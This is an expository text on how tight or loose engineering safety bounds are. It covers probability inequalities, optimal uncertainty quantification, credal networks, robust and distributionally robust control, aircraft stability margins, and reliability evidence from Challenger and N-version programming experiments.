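A safety bound can be true and still be too loose to use. The set of probabilities may be wider than the evidence requires, the calculation may combine worst cases that cannot occur together, or engineers may have approximated a calculation they could not do exactly. Reducing one kind of looseness often increases another. Engineers can narrow the set by adding what they know, but the extra constraints tend to make the worst case harder to compute, and simplifying the problem raises the bound. For the robot in the previous section, the rectangular set made the calculation easy but raised the bound from 0.24 to 0.36.

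### A load five standard deviations above the mean

Suppose a lifting platform fails at 150 tonnes, and its loads average 100 tonnes with a standard deviation of 10. The limit is five standard deviations above the mean, so if the loads follow a normal distribution, the platform fails about 3 times in 10 million lifts. If engineers know only the mean and standard deviation, the upper probability of failure is 1 in 26, more than 100,000 times as high.

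This figure comes from an inequality Cantelli published in 1928. *Sharp Inequalities of Bienaymé-Chebyshev and Gauß Type for Possibly Asymmetric Intervals* (Ion, Klaassen and van den Heuvel, 2022) gives a short proof. Let Z be the load's distance above the mean, in standard deviations. The quantity ((1 + 5Z)/26)² is at least 1 whenever Z is 5 or more, and it is never negative, so its average is at least the failure probability. Since Z has mean 0 and variance 1, that average is 1/26. Nobody can lower the bound without more information, because a distribution with loads of 98 tonnes on 25 lifts out of 26 and exactly 150 tonnes on the other reaches it.

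Ion and colleagues also list the best possible bounds for distributions of various shapes:

| What engineers know about the load | Upper probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Mean and standard deviation only | 1 in 26 |
| Also that the distribution is symmetric | 1 in 50 |
| Also that it has a single peak | 1 in 58 |
| Also that it is symmetric with a single peak | 1 in 112 |
| That it is normal | 1 in 3.5 million |

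Assuming a single peak is often reasonable, for example when a factory checks that its products stay within specification, but it lowers the bound by only a little over half. Even with symmetry, the bound is about 30,000 times the normal model's failure probability. That probability is tiny because the normal distribution's tail falls so fast, and engineers usually have the least data about the tail.

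Physical limits on the load lower the bound only if they rule out one of the two loads in the worst distribution, 98 and 150 tonnes. If loads must lie between 0 and 160 tonnes, the bound is still 1 in 26.

Limits help much more if the load is the total of many independent parts. Imagine 100 crates, each equally likely to be empty or to weigh 2 tonnes, so that the total again has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. Hoeffding's inequality, which appears in *One Hundred Probability and Statistics Inequalities* (2021), uses only the crates' independence, their average and their range. It bounds the probability that the total reaches 150 tonnes by

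```
exp( −2 × 50² / (100 × 2²) ) = exp(−12.5)
```

or about 4 in a million. Most of this improvement depends on independence. Suppose a loading error makes every crate weigh 2 tonnes once in 1,000 lifts. The standard deviation rises only from 10 to about 10.5, so the records would look much the same, but the platform now fails some 270 times as often as the bound allows.

Whether 1 in 26 is too cautious depends on what else engineers know. Engineers who have measured the standard deviation accurately have probably recorded many loads, and about 80 loads without a failure are enough to bring the 95 per cent upper bound down to 1 in 26. Ignoring a longer record makes the set wider than the evidence requires. But an engineer who has only a supplier's figures for the mean and standard deviation could tighten the bound only by making a further assumption.

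### Worst cases made of a few points

Ready-made inequalities exist only for fairly simple problems. Owhadi, Sullivan and colleagues (2010), in *Optimal Uncertainty Quantification*, treat the bound as an optimization problem. They look for the highest failure probability consistent with everything engineers know about the system's inputs and its response to them. If this probability is below the acceptable limit, they certify the system. If even the lowest consistent probability is above the limit, they reject it. Otherwise, there is not enough information to decide.

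The search covers infinitely many distributions, but Owhadi and colleagues prove that engineers need to consider only those concentrated on a few points. If the inputs are independent and the only constraint is on the average response, two possible values per input are enough, so three inputs leave six values and three probabilities to find. The worst load distribution for the platform also had only two values.

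They apply this to a laboratory test in which a small steel ball hits a steel plate at more than 2 kilometres per second. They take the gunner's point of view, so failure means that the ball does not go through. The plate's thickness, the angle of impact and the ball's speed are independent and vary within known limits, and the average hole measures between 5.5 and 7.5 mm². A formula fitted to 56 experiments gives the size of the hole. The upper probability of failure depends on how much of this the calculation uses:

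| Information used | Upper probability of failure |
|---|---|
| How much each input can change the hole, with McDiarmid's inequality | 66.4% |
| The same information, with the best possible bound | 43.7% |
| The formula for the hole | 37.9% |
| The formula, and a median speed of 2.45 km/s | 30.0% |
| The formula, and an angle that is always 30° | 28.0% |
| The formula, and inputs spread uniformly over their ranges | 3.8% |

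McDiarmid's inequality is a general result about functions of independent variables. Replacing it with the best possible bound lowers the figure from 66.4 to 43.7 per cent without any new evidence, so this part of the looseness came from the inequality. The later reductions all come from extra information. Owhadi and colleagues stress that the gap between 28 and 3.8 per cent is not a fault in their method, because the lower figure requires exact knowledge of how the inputs vary.

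In the worst distribution found, the plate has its minimum thickness 62 per cent of the time and its maximum thickness 38 per cent of the time, every impact is head-on, and the ball is just too slow to go through the thick plates. The formula gives a hole of about 8.85 mm² in the thin plates, so the average hole area is 0.62 × 8.85, or about 5.5 mm², the smallest the constraint allows.

Engineers can use such a result to decide what to measure next. Because the worst case involves only head-on impacts, lowering the maximum angle would not change the bound, but controlling the thickness more tightly should reduce it. Owhadi and colleagues also calculate what a proposed experiment could prove. Suppose a failure rate of 30 per cent is acceptable, and the experiment measures the share of balls that travel faster than 2.45 km/s. A share above 60 per cent would prove the system acceptable, because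 no distribution with a failure rate above 30 per cent is consistent with that share. If the acceptable rate is 10 per cent, the share would have to exceed 90 per cent.

Even when the problem is reduced to a few points, a computer may not find the right ones. The 37.9 per cent came from a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines trial solutions, and Owhadi and colleagues have not proved that it converges to the true maximum. *Convex Optimal Uncertainty Quantification* (2013) gives conditions under which the reduced problem is convex. A standard solver can then find the global maximum, because any local solution of a convex problem is also a global one.

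### A budget of uncertainty

In its original form, robust optimization uses no probabilities and requires a design to work for every combination of values in a set, however unlikely. A platform for the 100 crates would have to carry 200 tonnes in case every crate was full. Kuhn and colleagues say the method can be too conservative partly because it treats all combinations equally.

Bertsimas and Sim proposed a compromise in *The Price of Robustness* (2004). The engineer chooses a *budget of uncertainty* Γ and designs for the case in which at most Γ of the uncertain quantities take their worst values together. For the crates, the platform would have to carry 100 + Γ tonnes. It is certain to hold if no more than Γ crates are full and the rest weigh 1 tonne or less. If the n quantities are independent and vary symmetrically around their central values, there is also a guarantee for the cases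 outside the budget, because the total exceeds the design load with a probability of at most

```
exp( −Γ² / 2n )
```

A budget of 50 for 100 crates gives exp(−12.5), so the 150-tonne platform has the same guarantee as before. The budget needed for a given guarantee grows only with the square root of n. A bound of one in a million requires a budget of 53 for 100 crates and 526 for 10,000 crates, which is about 5 per cent of n.

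In one example, Bertsimas and Sim choose the most valuable selection from 200 items under a weight limit, when each item's weight may be wrong by up to 10 per cent. Protecting against every combination of errors reduces the selection's value by 5.5 per cent. Accepting a 0.6 per cent chance of exceeding the limit reduces it by only 1.5 per cent, and even accepting a chance of just 5 in a billion reduces it by only 3.3 per cent. The method also adds little computation, because a linear program remains linear when a budget is added.

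The probabilities in this example depend on the errors being independent. If one faulty scale weighed all the items, their errors would tend to go in the same direction, and the 0.6 per cent figure would no longer hold. Full protection would still hold as long as no error exceeded 10 per cent.

### One unknown for every combination

Natural extension, the method that gave the tightest bounds for the two-channel shutdown system, does not require independence. Its linear program had four unknowns, one for each combination of working and failed channels. A plant with n components has 2ⁿ combinations, which is about a million for 20 components and a million billion for 50. The program can therefore be too large to write down even if there are only a dozen judgements about the plant, each adding one constraint.

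Rewriting the program more cleverly does not remove the difficulty. Finger (2019) explains in *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* that even checking whether a list of exact probabilities is consistent is NP-complete. In his example, a doctor believes that a disease requires at least two of three genes, while studies find each gene in 60 per cent of patients. These claims conflict because the studies imply that patients have an average of 1.8 of the genes, which is fewer than two. Simple arithmetic is enough to check three genes, but no known method is fast for every long list of such statements.

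If k judgements are consistent, they always have a solution in which at most k + 1 combinations have positive probability. Solvers use this fact in *column generation*. They start with a few combinations, solve the small program, and use its dual values to look for another combination that would improve the answer. Finger describes how a solver for logical formulas can do this search without listing every combination.

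Engineers who use column generation to find a worst case have to let it finish. For the two channels, a solver might start with the three combinations in which at least one channel works. These are enough to match both failure rates, and the small program gives a maximum joint failure probability of zero. The maximum rises to one in 1,000 only when the solver adds the combination in which both channels fail.

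### Credal networks

Engineers can simplify a large model by stating which variables directly influence which others. A *credal network* is a diagram of these influences, together with a credal set for each variable given the values of the variables that influence it. If every credal set contains only one distribution, the network is a *Bayesian network*.

The diagram reduces the number of probabilities that engineers have to specify, but computing a bound can still be hard. Mauá and colleagues compare the difficulty under two notions of independence:

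| Shape of the network | Strong independence | Epistemic irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| A chain of hidden states, predicting the latest from earlier sensor readings | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| A tree, in which each variable has at most one direct influence | NP-hard | Polynomial time |
| At most one path between any two variables | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Several paths between some variables | NP^PP-hard | NP^PP-hard |

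NP^PP contains the problems a computer could solve quickly if it could guess the worst distribution and call on a second machine to calculate probabilities under it. Even with the right guess, that calculation can be hard, as it is for an ordinary Bayesian network.

Under strong independence, the worst case is at an extreme point of the set, so a computer could in principle find it by checking every extreme point. But *Inference in Polytrees with Sets of Probabilities* (2012) describes a small network with 4¹⁸ potential extreme points, or about 69 billion. If each variable had three possible values and each local set had three extreme points, the number would be 3⁶⁹, which has 33 digits.

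In a network where every variable has two values and at most one path connects any two variables, the 2U algorithm finds exact bounds in polynomial time under strong independence. *Propositional and Relational Bayesian Networks Associated with Imprecise and Qualitative Probabilistic Assesments* (2012) extends this to two-valued networks in which some parts have several paths between variables, provided that every probability in those parts is exact and the parts connect to each other without loops. Finding the bounds is then about as hard as calculating probabilities in a Bayesian network of the same shape. Engineers may therefore be able to keep the calculation manageable by using imprecise probabilities only in the simpler parts of a model.

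For trees, bounds are easier to compute under epistemic irrelevance than under strong independence, which is the stronger assumption. Every distribution that satisfies strong independence also satisfies epistemic irrelevance, so an engineer who believes in strong independence can compute a sound bound under irrelevance, though it will be somewhat looser. In an example from Mauá and colleagues with four two-valued variables, the upper probability of an event after one observation is 3/7 (43 per cent) under strong independence and 15/28 (54 per cent) under irrelevance.

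### Programs with unknown probabilities

Two projects from 2026 let engineers describe a system as a short program, with some choices left unspecified, and compute the bounds automatically.

Liell-Cock and Staton translate such a program into a *binary decision diagram*, a compact chart of which combinations of choices lead to which results. This reduces the work for each setting of the unknown probabilities, but the number of settings still doubles with each unknown. They note that computing tight bounds is #P-hard in general, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. They tested their methods on urns with up to 15 colours of ball. The largest had 13 unknowns and therefore 8,192 settings.

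Their faster method, interval arithmetic, gives loose bounds because it can combine worst cases that cannot occur together. Suppose a sensor reads 10 units too high with probability q/2 and 10 units too low with probability q/2, where q is unknown. Its average error is zero whatever q is. Interval arithmetic treats the two appearances of q as unrelated, so it allows q to be 1 for high readings and 0 for low ones, or the reverse, and gives an average error between −5 and 5. One of Liell-Cock and Staton's examples has the same structure and gives the same range.

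*noDice* (Gürtler and Kaminski, 2026) computes the exact highest probability of a result given some observations. In its main example, a plane is about to land while a vehicle crosses the runway. At each step the vehicle has either a 50 or a 75 per cent chance of moving on, and the rule for which chance applies is unknown. A sensor reports the correct position 90 per cent of the time and a random one otherwise. After readings that show the vehicle before the runway, on it and past it, the probability that it is still on the runway is at most 3.6 per cent.

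Replacing each unknown choice with a fair coin toss gives about 2.2 per cent in this example. Gürtler and Kaminski point out that in other programs the result can be arbitrarily far below the true maximum.

They also show that engineers cannot always find the worst case one part at a time. Their example amounts to a system that is equally likely to run in normal or backup mode. In normal mode it fails 75 per cent of the time. In backup mode it must first pass a check. The chance of passing and the chance of then failing are either both 50 per cent or both 5 per cent, and we don't know which. For backup mode alone, 50 per cent is worse. But if we learn only that the system has not failed a check, the overall failure probability is 67 per cent with the 50 per cent setting and 72 per cent with the 5 per cent setting. This is because when the check is hard to pass, a system that has not failed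 it is more likely to be in normal mode, where it usually fails. An engineer who chose the worst setting for each part separately would therefore report 67 per cent when the worst case is 72 per cent.

Gürtler and Kaminski find the true maximum by turning the whole program into a Markov decision process. They use decision diagrams to remove redundant states, which makes the process much smaller. On some benchmarks, their tool is faster than the best general-purpose tools. However, the tool handles only loop-free programs whose variables have finitely many values. A controller that runs indefinitely or has continuous sensor readings needs a different method or a simplified model.

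### Bounds from above and below

An approximate safety bound may overestimate the true worst case but must not underestimate it. If engineers enlarge the set of distributions, drop a constraint, use interval arithmetic or accept a suboptimal dual solution, the result is at least as high as the true worst case. A search for bad cases gives a result no higher than the true worst case, because every distribution it finds is in the set. The true worst case may be much worse than any the search has found.

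Liell-Cock and Staton's third method is a search of this kind. It starts with every unknown probability at one half and adjusts them all in whichever direction makes the result worse. This is much faster than trying every setting, but it can stop at a point where no small change makes the result worse, although a larger change would. On the urns, it was accurate only up to nine colours (seven unknowns). Restarting from random points often helps, but it cannot prove that no worse result exists.

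The genetic algorithm's 37.9 per cent for the steel plates has the same weakness, but we can bound the true maximum from above by dropping the requirement that the inputs be independent. The formula never gives a hole larger than about 9.5 mm², so if the average hole is at least 5.5 mm², at least 58 per cent of the balls must go through. The failure probability is therefore at most 42 per cent, and the worst case for independent inputs is between 37.9 and 42 per cent.

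The two figures are often enough for a decision. If the limit is 45 per cent, the relaxation shows that the system passes. If it is 35 per cent, the search has found a distribution in the set that violates the limit, so more computing cannot produce a guarantee, and engineers need new evidence or a better design. They need a better calculation only if the limit lies between the two figures, for example at 40 per cent. Engineers in robust control often compute both kinds of bound for the structured singular value, a measure of how much uncertainty a control system can tolerate, because its exact value is NP-hard to compute.

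## What does robust control show?

By the 1970s, control engineers could calculate the best controller for a given model of a machine. The standard design, the *linear-quadratic-Gaussian* (LQG) controller, estimates the machine's state from noisy sensor readings and acts on the estimate. It has the lowest average loss if the machine responds linearly, the noise is Gaussian and the model is exactly right.

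Engineers use *stability margins* to measure how wrong a model can be before the system becomes unstable, meaning that small deviations grow instead of dying out. The *gain margin* is how far the strength of the machine's response can depart from the model before this happens. The *phase margin* is how much extra lag the system can tolerate, measured as an angle, where a full cycle is 360 degrees. If sensors measure the whole state, the controller doesn't have to estimate it, and for every machine the optimal design tolerates either a response of any strength above half the modelled value or up to 60 degrees of extra lag. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026) relies on this guarantee at every flight condition.

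Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, asked what margins remain once the controller has to estimate the state. The whole abstract reads "There are none." Let m be the true strength of the response divided by the modelled strength. In Doyle's counterexample, the system can be stable only if

```
1 + (1 − m) d f > 0,     or     m < 1 + 1/(d f)
```

Here d grows with the disturbances the designer assumes, and f grows with the weight the designer puts on accuracy rather than control effort. Both can be arbitrarily large, so the limit on m can be arbitrarily close to 1. *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement learning* (2018) works through a digital version with both settings at 1,000. The system becomes unstable if the response is 2 per cent weaker than modelled or 0.07 per cent stronger, as it could be with a motor slightly more powerful than its data sheet states.

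Many LQG controllers have much better margins than this, but designers have to check each one. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) gives a limit on the model error that an LQG controller can tolerate, but the limit depends on the problem. *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors* (2026) reports a practical case in which every LQG controller that beat a hand-tuned one on both performance measures had a poor phase margin. Adding a worst-case bound to the design problem remedied this.

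### Sets of dynamics

Robust control replaces the single model with a set, such as every machine whose response is between half and twice the modelled strength. Usually no probabilities are assigned to these machines, which is equivalent to a credal set containing every distribution over them. The upper probability of instability is 0 if the controller stabilises them all, and 1 if it fails on even one, because some distribution puts all its weight on that machine.

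Robust control does not produce failure rates by itself. If engineers can show that the real machine is in the set with probability at least 1 − ε, the probability of instability is at most ε, but they need other evidence for ε. People working with credal sets can draw on robust control's experience with choosing sets, computing worst cases and finding out what the sets left out.

Engineers analyse a set by drawing the system as a loop of two boxes. One box, M, contains everything they know, including the controller, and the other, Δ, contains the unknown errors. The size of a box is the most it can amplify a signal. By the *small-gain theorem*, the loop is stable if each box is stable by itself and the product of their sizes is less than 1. If the product is 0.5, a disturbance of size 1 returns as at most 0.5 after one trip round the loop, then 0.25, and so on, so the total never exceeds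 2. This holds even if Δ is nonlinear or changes over time, as long as its size stays within the limit.

The theorem can be very conservative if engineers know more about Δ than its size. Suppose two signals pass through

```
M = |  0    10 |
    | 0.1    0 |
```

The size of M is 10, so the theorem guarantees stability for any Δ smaller than 0.1. That limit is exact if Δ can be any 2 × 2 matrix. With a link of strength 0.1 from the first output to the second input, each round trip multiplies the signal by 10 × 0.1 = 1, so the signal never dies out.

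Now suppose the errors are in two separate components, so that δ₁ affects only the first signal and δ₂ only the second. A signal has to pass through both errors before it returns, and the round trip multiplies it by

```
10 × δ₁ × 0.1 × δ₂ = δ₁ δ₂
```

This is below 1 whenever both errors are below 1. The system therefore tolerates errors ten times as large as the small-gain theorem suggests.

The *structured singular value*, μ, takes this structure into account. It is 1 divided by the size of the smallest permitted Δ that brings the loop to the edge of instability. Here μ is 10 if Δ can be any matrix, and 1 if the errors are separate. But the tenfold improvement depends on the errors being separate. If heat from one component disturbs the other, a cross-link of only 0.1 can destabilise the loop. Assuming that two shutdown channels are independent carries the same kind of risk.

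### Computing the structured singular value

Braatz, Young and colleagues (1994) proved in *Computational Complexity of μ Calculation* that computing μ exactly is NP-hard if some or all of the errors are real numbers, such as an unknown mass or stiffness. They showed that a quadratic optimization problem already known to be hard can be rewritten as a μ problem of roughly the same size. Computing μ stays hard if engineers add complex-valued errors to represent unmodelled dynamics.

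Engineers therefore compute bounds on μ. For an upper bound, they change the units of the signals and apply the small-gain theorem again. In the example, measuring the first signal in units ten times as large turns both non-zero entries of M into 1, so the size of M falls from 10 to 1. For a lower bound, they search for errors that destabilise the loop, such as δ₁ = δ₂ = 1. Both bounds are 1 in this case, so μ is 1. As with other worst-case searches, only the upper bound is a guarantee.

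With complex errors in at most three separate blocks, the best choice of units always gives the exact answer. Real errors are harder to handle. Young and Doyle's search for lower bounds "usually gives good answers", but it can fail to converge when every error is real, even for a simple mass on a spring. In *A Gain-Based Lower Bound Algorithm for Real and Mixed µ Problems*, Seiler, Packard and Balas report another search that was fast and gave good lower bounds on small and medium-sized problems. When a search for a lower bound fails, engineers still have a valid guarantee but cannot tell how conservative it is. Unless P equals NP, no fast method can keep the gap between the upper and lower bounds below a fixed factor on every problem with real errors.

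### Learning controllers and a missing lag

An *adaptive controller* adjusts its own settings while it runs, so engineers don't need to know the machine's parameters in advance. Around 1980, several groups proved that their adaptive controllers were stable whatever those parameters were. The proofs applied only when engineers knew the machine's *relative degree*, which is roughly the number of lags between a control action and its effect.

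*Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) tested what happens when this assumption is slightly wrong. The controller's model had a single one-second lag, while the simulated machine had two more lags, each about a fifteenth of a second.

| Command | Disturbance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Constant plus a wave at 16.1 radians per second | None | Unstable within 20 seconds |
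| Constant plus a wave at 8 radians per second | None | No instability in 20 seconds |
| Constant | Wave at 16.1 radians per second | Unstable within about a minute |
| Constant | Wave at 8 radians per second | Unstable within about ten minutes |
| Zero | Constant | Unstable within about 20 minutes |

The adaptation rule multiplies the output error by another signal in the loop and sums the product over time. If both signals contain a wave of the same frequency, their product usually has a non-zero average, so the sum keeps growing. The controller's settings then drift until the extra lags make the system unstable. The same system would have been stable with the settings frozen at their starting values.

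Smaller disturbances only delay the failure, and a short test could easily miss it. The time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains in the output, so halving that disturbance makes the system last four times as long.

The stability proofs were correct, but the machine was outside the set they covered, which included every value of the parameters but none of the extra lags. In a commentary printed with the paper by Rohrs and colleagues, Karl Johan Åström recommends checking whether the incoming signals are varied enough to learn from. If they aren't, the controller can add small test signals or stop adapting. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues later proved robustness to unmodelled dynamics for linear machines whose full state can be measured. Their method keeps the adjustable settings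 within a fixed boundary.

### A limit on every controller

Engineers can guard against missing dynamics by enlarging the set, but there may be no controller that works for every machine in the larger set. A result by Hendrik Bode helps to explain why. The *sensitivity* S(ω) is the factor by which feedback multiplies a disturbance of frequency ω. Values below 1 are good, and a high peak means that the system is close to instability. If the loop's response falls off fast enough at high frequencies, then

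```
∫ ln |S(ω)| dω = π × (sum of the machine's unstable growth rates)
```

where the integral runs over all frequencies from zero upwards, and any unstable growth rates in the controller also count. For a stable machine and controller the total is zero, so reducing disturbances at some frequencies must amplify them at others. For an unstable machine the total is positive, so there is more amplification than reduction.

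Stein (2003), in a published lecture called "Respect the Unstable", applies this to the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings. Without its controller, a small pitching motion would double in about 0.12 seconds, which is a growth rate of 6 per second. Stein estimated that the hardware responded predictably only up to 40 radians per second, and the design called for good performance up to 3. Spreading the unavoidable amplification as evenly as possible gives a peak sensitivity of

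```
exp( (6π + 3) / 40 ) = 1.7
```

The figure would be 1.08 for a stable aircraft with the same hardware and performance. Stein's best design had a phase margin of 35 degrees, but the military specification required 45. Several teams had searched for a controller that met it, and the X-29 flew only because the authorities relaxed the specification.

Grauer (2025) rechecked the calculation for NASA in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*. The figure of 40 was about right, but Stein had attributed it to the airframe and the flight computer, while Grauer traces it to the interaction between the control law and the actuators that move the control surfaces. An engineer who used the actuators' own limit of about 20 would have predicted a peak near 3, which is too pessimistic. Bode's integral is exact, but an estimate based on it also depends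 on how well engineers know the usable range of frequencies. Grauer concludes that Stein's method gives useful insight but is too imprecise for design.

### Designing against sampled cases

Instead of finding the exact worst case, engineers can draw examples at random. In the *scenario approach*, which Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi developed in the 2000s, they sample N possible machines or disturbances and find the best design that meets the requirement on all of them. If the problem is convex and the design has d adjustable settings, a later version of the theorem requires

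```
N ≥ (2/ε) (ln(1/β) + d)
```

With confidence 1 − β, the design then violates the requirement in at most a share ε of cases from the same distribution. For ten settings, an ε of 1 per cent and a β of one in a million, 4,764 samples are enough. Reducing β to one in a billion raises this only to 6,145. The required number of samples, N, does not depend on how many uncertain quantities the machine has, unlike for a Wasserstein ball that has to contain the true distribution. But N grows in proportion to 1/ε, so guaranteeing a violation rate of at most one in a million would take about 48 million samples.

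In the simplest case, engineers choose only the strength of a beam, and the guarantee comes from making it just strong enough for the largest of N sampled loads. The beam can fail under more than a fraction ε of loads only if none of the N samples came from the heaviest fraction ε. The chance of that is (1 − ε)ᴺ, which gives the familiar rule that, with 95 per cent confidence, the beam will fail under at most about 3/N of loads.

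Engineers can bound a design's failure probability from samples without knowing the distribution, provided the samples come from the distribution the design will meet in service. Suppose they simulate a spring with its stiffness spread evenly over a range, and the design fails only for the stiffest 1 per cent. A bound of 1 per cent then holds in the simulation, but if the factory receives a batch of springs from the stiff end of the range, every one of them could fail. Engineers can double the bound to 2 per cent if they have evidence that no stiffness is more than twice as common in service as in the simulation.

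### Distributionally robust control

Recent work on *distributionally robust control* reintroduces probabilities by choosing the controller with the lowest worst-case expected cost over a set of disturbance distributions, often a Wasserstein ball around recorded data. *Continuous-Time Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Control* (2026), for example, sets the radius so that the ball contains the true distribution with a chosen confidence.

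In *The Price of Distributional Robustness in Linear Quadratic Control*, Martin and Belgioioso (2026) bound the performance lost to this protection, compared with a controller designed with knowledge of the true distribution. If the ball contains that distribution, the loss grows at most in proportion to the radius when the radius is small, and at most with its square when it is larger.

The simulations modelled an unstable system with two state variables over five time steps, using between 50 and 50,000 recorded samples. With 50 or 100 samples, a small radius reduced the true cost, because a controller optimised on so few samples fits their chance features. With larger samples, increasing the radius only raised the cost.

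The number of samples needed to guarantee that the extra cost stays within a given limit is a bigger problem. The system had 14 random quantities, so halving that limit multiplies the required number of samples by up to 2¹⁴, or 16,384. Martin and Belgioioso call the number needed for their own experiment prohibitively large. In the simulations, their cost bound often held even when the true distribution was outside the ball, which suggests that the theory can greatly overestimate the data needed when there are many random quantities.

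A guarantee of low expected cost is also weaker than a guarantee of low failure probability. The cost in these problems is quadratic, so when the disturbances average zero, the expected cost depends only on their variances and correlations. Two distributions can therefore have the same expected cost even though one produces extreme disturbances much more often. For the lifting platform in the previous section, the upper failure probability was 1 in 26 when only the mean and standard deviation were known.

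Some researchers try to reduce the performance lost to robustness by reshaping the set. *Distributionally Robust Control with End-to-End Statistically Guaranteed Metric Learning* (2025) points out that an ordinary Wasserstein ball allows equal shifts in every direction, although some shifts affect control much more than others. It proposes learning the shape of the ball from the controller's performance. *Optimality of Linear Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) measures how much performance robustness loses under the nominal distribution and how much it gains in the worst case. Its test problems had two time steps, so they are much simpler than controlling a working aircraft.

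### Margins in flight

Aircraft developers have used sets of models for decades, in the form of required margins. Grauer gives typical flight-control requirements as a phase margin of 45 degrees and a gain margin of 6 decibels either way. The gain margin means that the aircraft must stay stable if its response is half or twice as strong as modelled. Each margin covers only one kind of error, so an aircraft can meet both and still become unstable when small errors of both kinds combine. Engineers therefore also check the peak sensitivity.

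Developers can change the requirements if an aircraft can't meet them. The X-59, NASA's quiet supersonic aircraft, is only about half as unstable as the X-29, but its structure begins to bend at lower frequencies, which leaves less room for control. It had difficulty meeting the military margins in parts of its flight envelope. Engineers argued that those margins were meant to cover an aircraft's whole service life, and derived lower ones for the X-59's mission. Grauer examined models of 203 flight conditions and found the aircraft's margins acceptable.

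The X-29's record gives some support to such judgements. The two aircraft made 374 test flights between 1984 and 1992, and neither was lost. But if we treat the flights as independent trials, the 95 per cent upper bound on the chance of losing an aircraft is about 0.8 per cent per flight, which would be far too high for an airliner.

Margins also leave out some ways of losing control. A prototype of the JAS-39 Gripen, a Swedish fighter, crashed while landing in 1989. According to media reports that Stein cites, the hardware worked, and the crash was caused by how the control laws behaved when the control surfaces reached their maximum speed. Ordinary margins come from linear models, which assume the surfaces can move as fast as the controller commands. In Stein's simulation of the X-29 with a limit on how fast the control surfaces could move, the aircraft handled small commands well but diverged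 once the commands became slightly too large.

Engineers cannot derive a failure probability from a margin of 6 decibels, even for the errors it covers, unless they know how often real aircraft differ from their models by more than the margin.

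## What does reliability engineering show?

Reliability engineers try to estimate how often real equipment fails, which a control margin leaves out. Before the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, found that the higher estimates came from working engineers and the lower ones from management. Feynman points out in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that management's figure means NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

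NASA flew 135 Shuttle missions and lost two Shuttles. If the chance of a loss was 1 in 100 per flight, the probability of losing at least two was 39 per cent. If it was 1 in 100,000, the probability was less than one in a million. Someone who had put both estimates in a credal set would have reported an upper probability of 1 in 100 per flight, which fits the record well.

*How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as other examples of how badly safety assessments can fail. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) says that expensive analyses of this kind are "so often wrong", and that the explanation need not be dishonesty. These examples are famous because something went wrong, so we cannot use them to estimate what share of assessments fail. Estimating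 that share requires testing an assumption on many systems at once.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and a voting system takes the majority answer. The method should be very reliable if the versions fail independently. The computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether they do in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Each of 27 students at two American universities wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students agreed not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their answers with an extensively tested reference program's.

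Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst gave the right answer 99 per cent of the time. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, including two inputs on which eight programs failed. The excess is about 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

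Individual pairs varied enormously:

| Versions, with failures per million inputs | Joint failures expected if independent | Joint failures observed | Largest number possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (71) and 12 (427) | 0.03 | 71 | 71 |
| 3 (2,297) and 25 (97) | 0.2 | 94 | 97 |
| 3 (2,297) and 20 (936) | 2 | 325 | 936 |
| 3 (2,297) and 22 (9,656) | 22 | 52 | 2,297 |
| 3 (2,297) and 24 (260) | 0.6 | 0 | 260 |

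The last column gives Fréchet's upper limit on the probability that two channels fail together, when engineers know only their separate failure rates. Versions 7 and 12 reached this limit because version 12 failed on every input that made version 7 fail, even though students at different universities had written them.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one forgot that when three points lie on a straight line, the angle at the chosen point can be either 0 or 180 degrees. About half of the 45 faults affected two or more programs.

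The experiment covered one problem, and the programs had at most about 1,000 lines. Most of the students had little professional experience, though the program by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with others. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, find clear evidence that N-version programming can improve on a single version, and Knight and Leveson did not conclude that it is useless. The technique has become much cheaper. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people have started experimenting with language models to produce many versions. They will need to measure joint failures too, since programs from the same model could easily share mistakes.

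### Common-cause factors

Instead of assuming independence, engineers often use a *common-cause factor*, β. This is the share of each channel's failures that come from a cause that disables every channel. If each of two channels fails with probability p and their other failures are independent, the joint failure probability is about

```
β p + ((1 − β) p)²
```

With p at one in 1,000 and β at 10 per cent, both channels fail together about once in 9,900 demands, almost always because of the common cause. Reducing β to 1 per cent lowers this to about once in 91,000. Adding a third channel hardly helps, because the common cause disables it too. With β at 10 per cent, three channels still fail together about once in 10,000 demands, whereas independence would imply once in a billion.

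The formula is an improvement only if β is about right. Engineers can estimate β from the records of similar equipment, but Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that low dependence in past software projects does not guarantee low dependence in the next. In the 1986 experiment, the share of a version's failures that coincided with another's ranged from none to all, so an average β would have been wrong for most pairs. If engineers instead give β a range and use its upper end, the result is a safety bound as long as the range is right.

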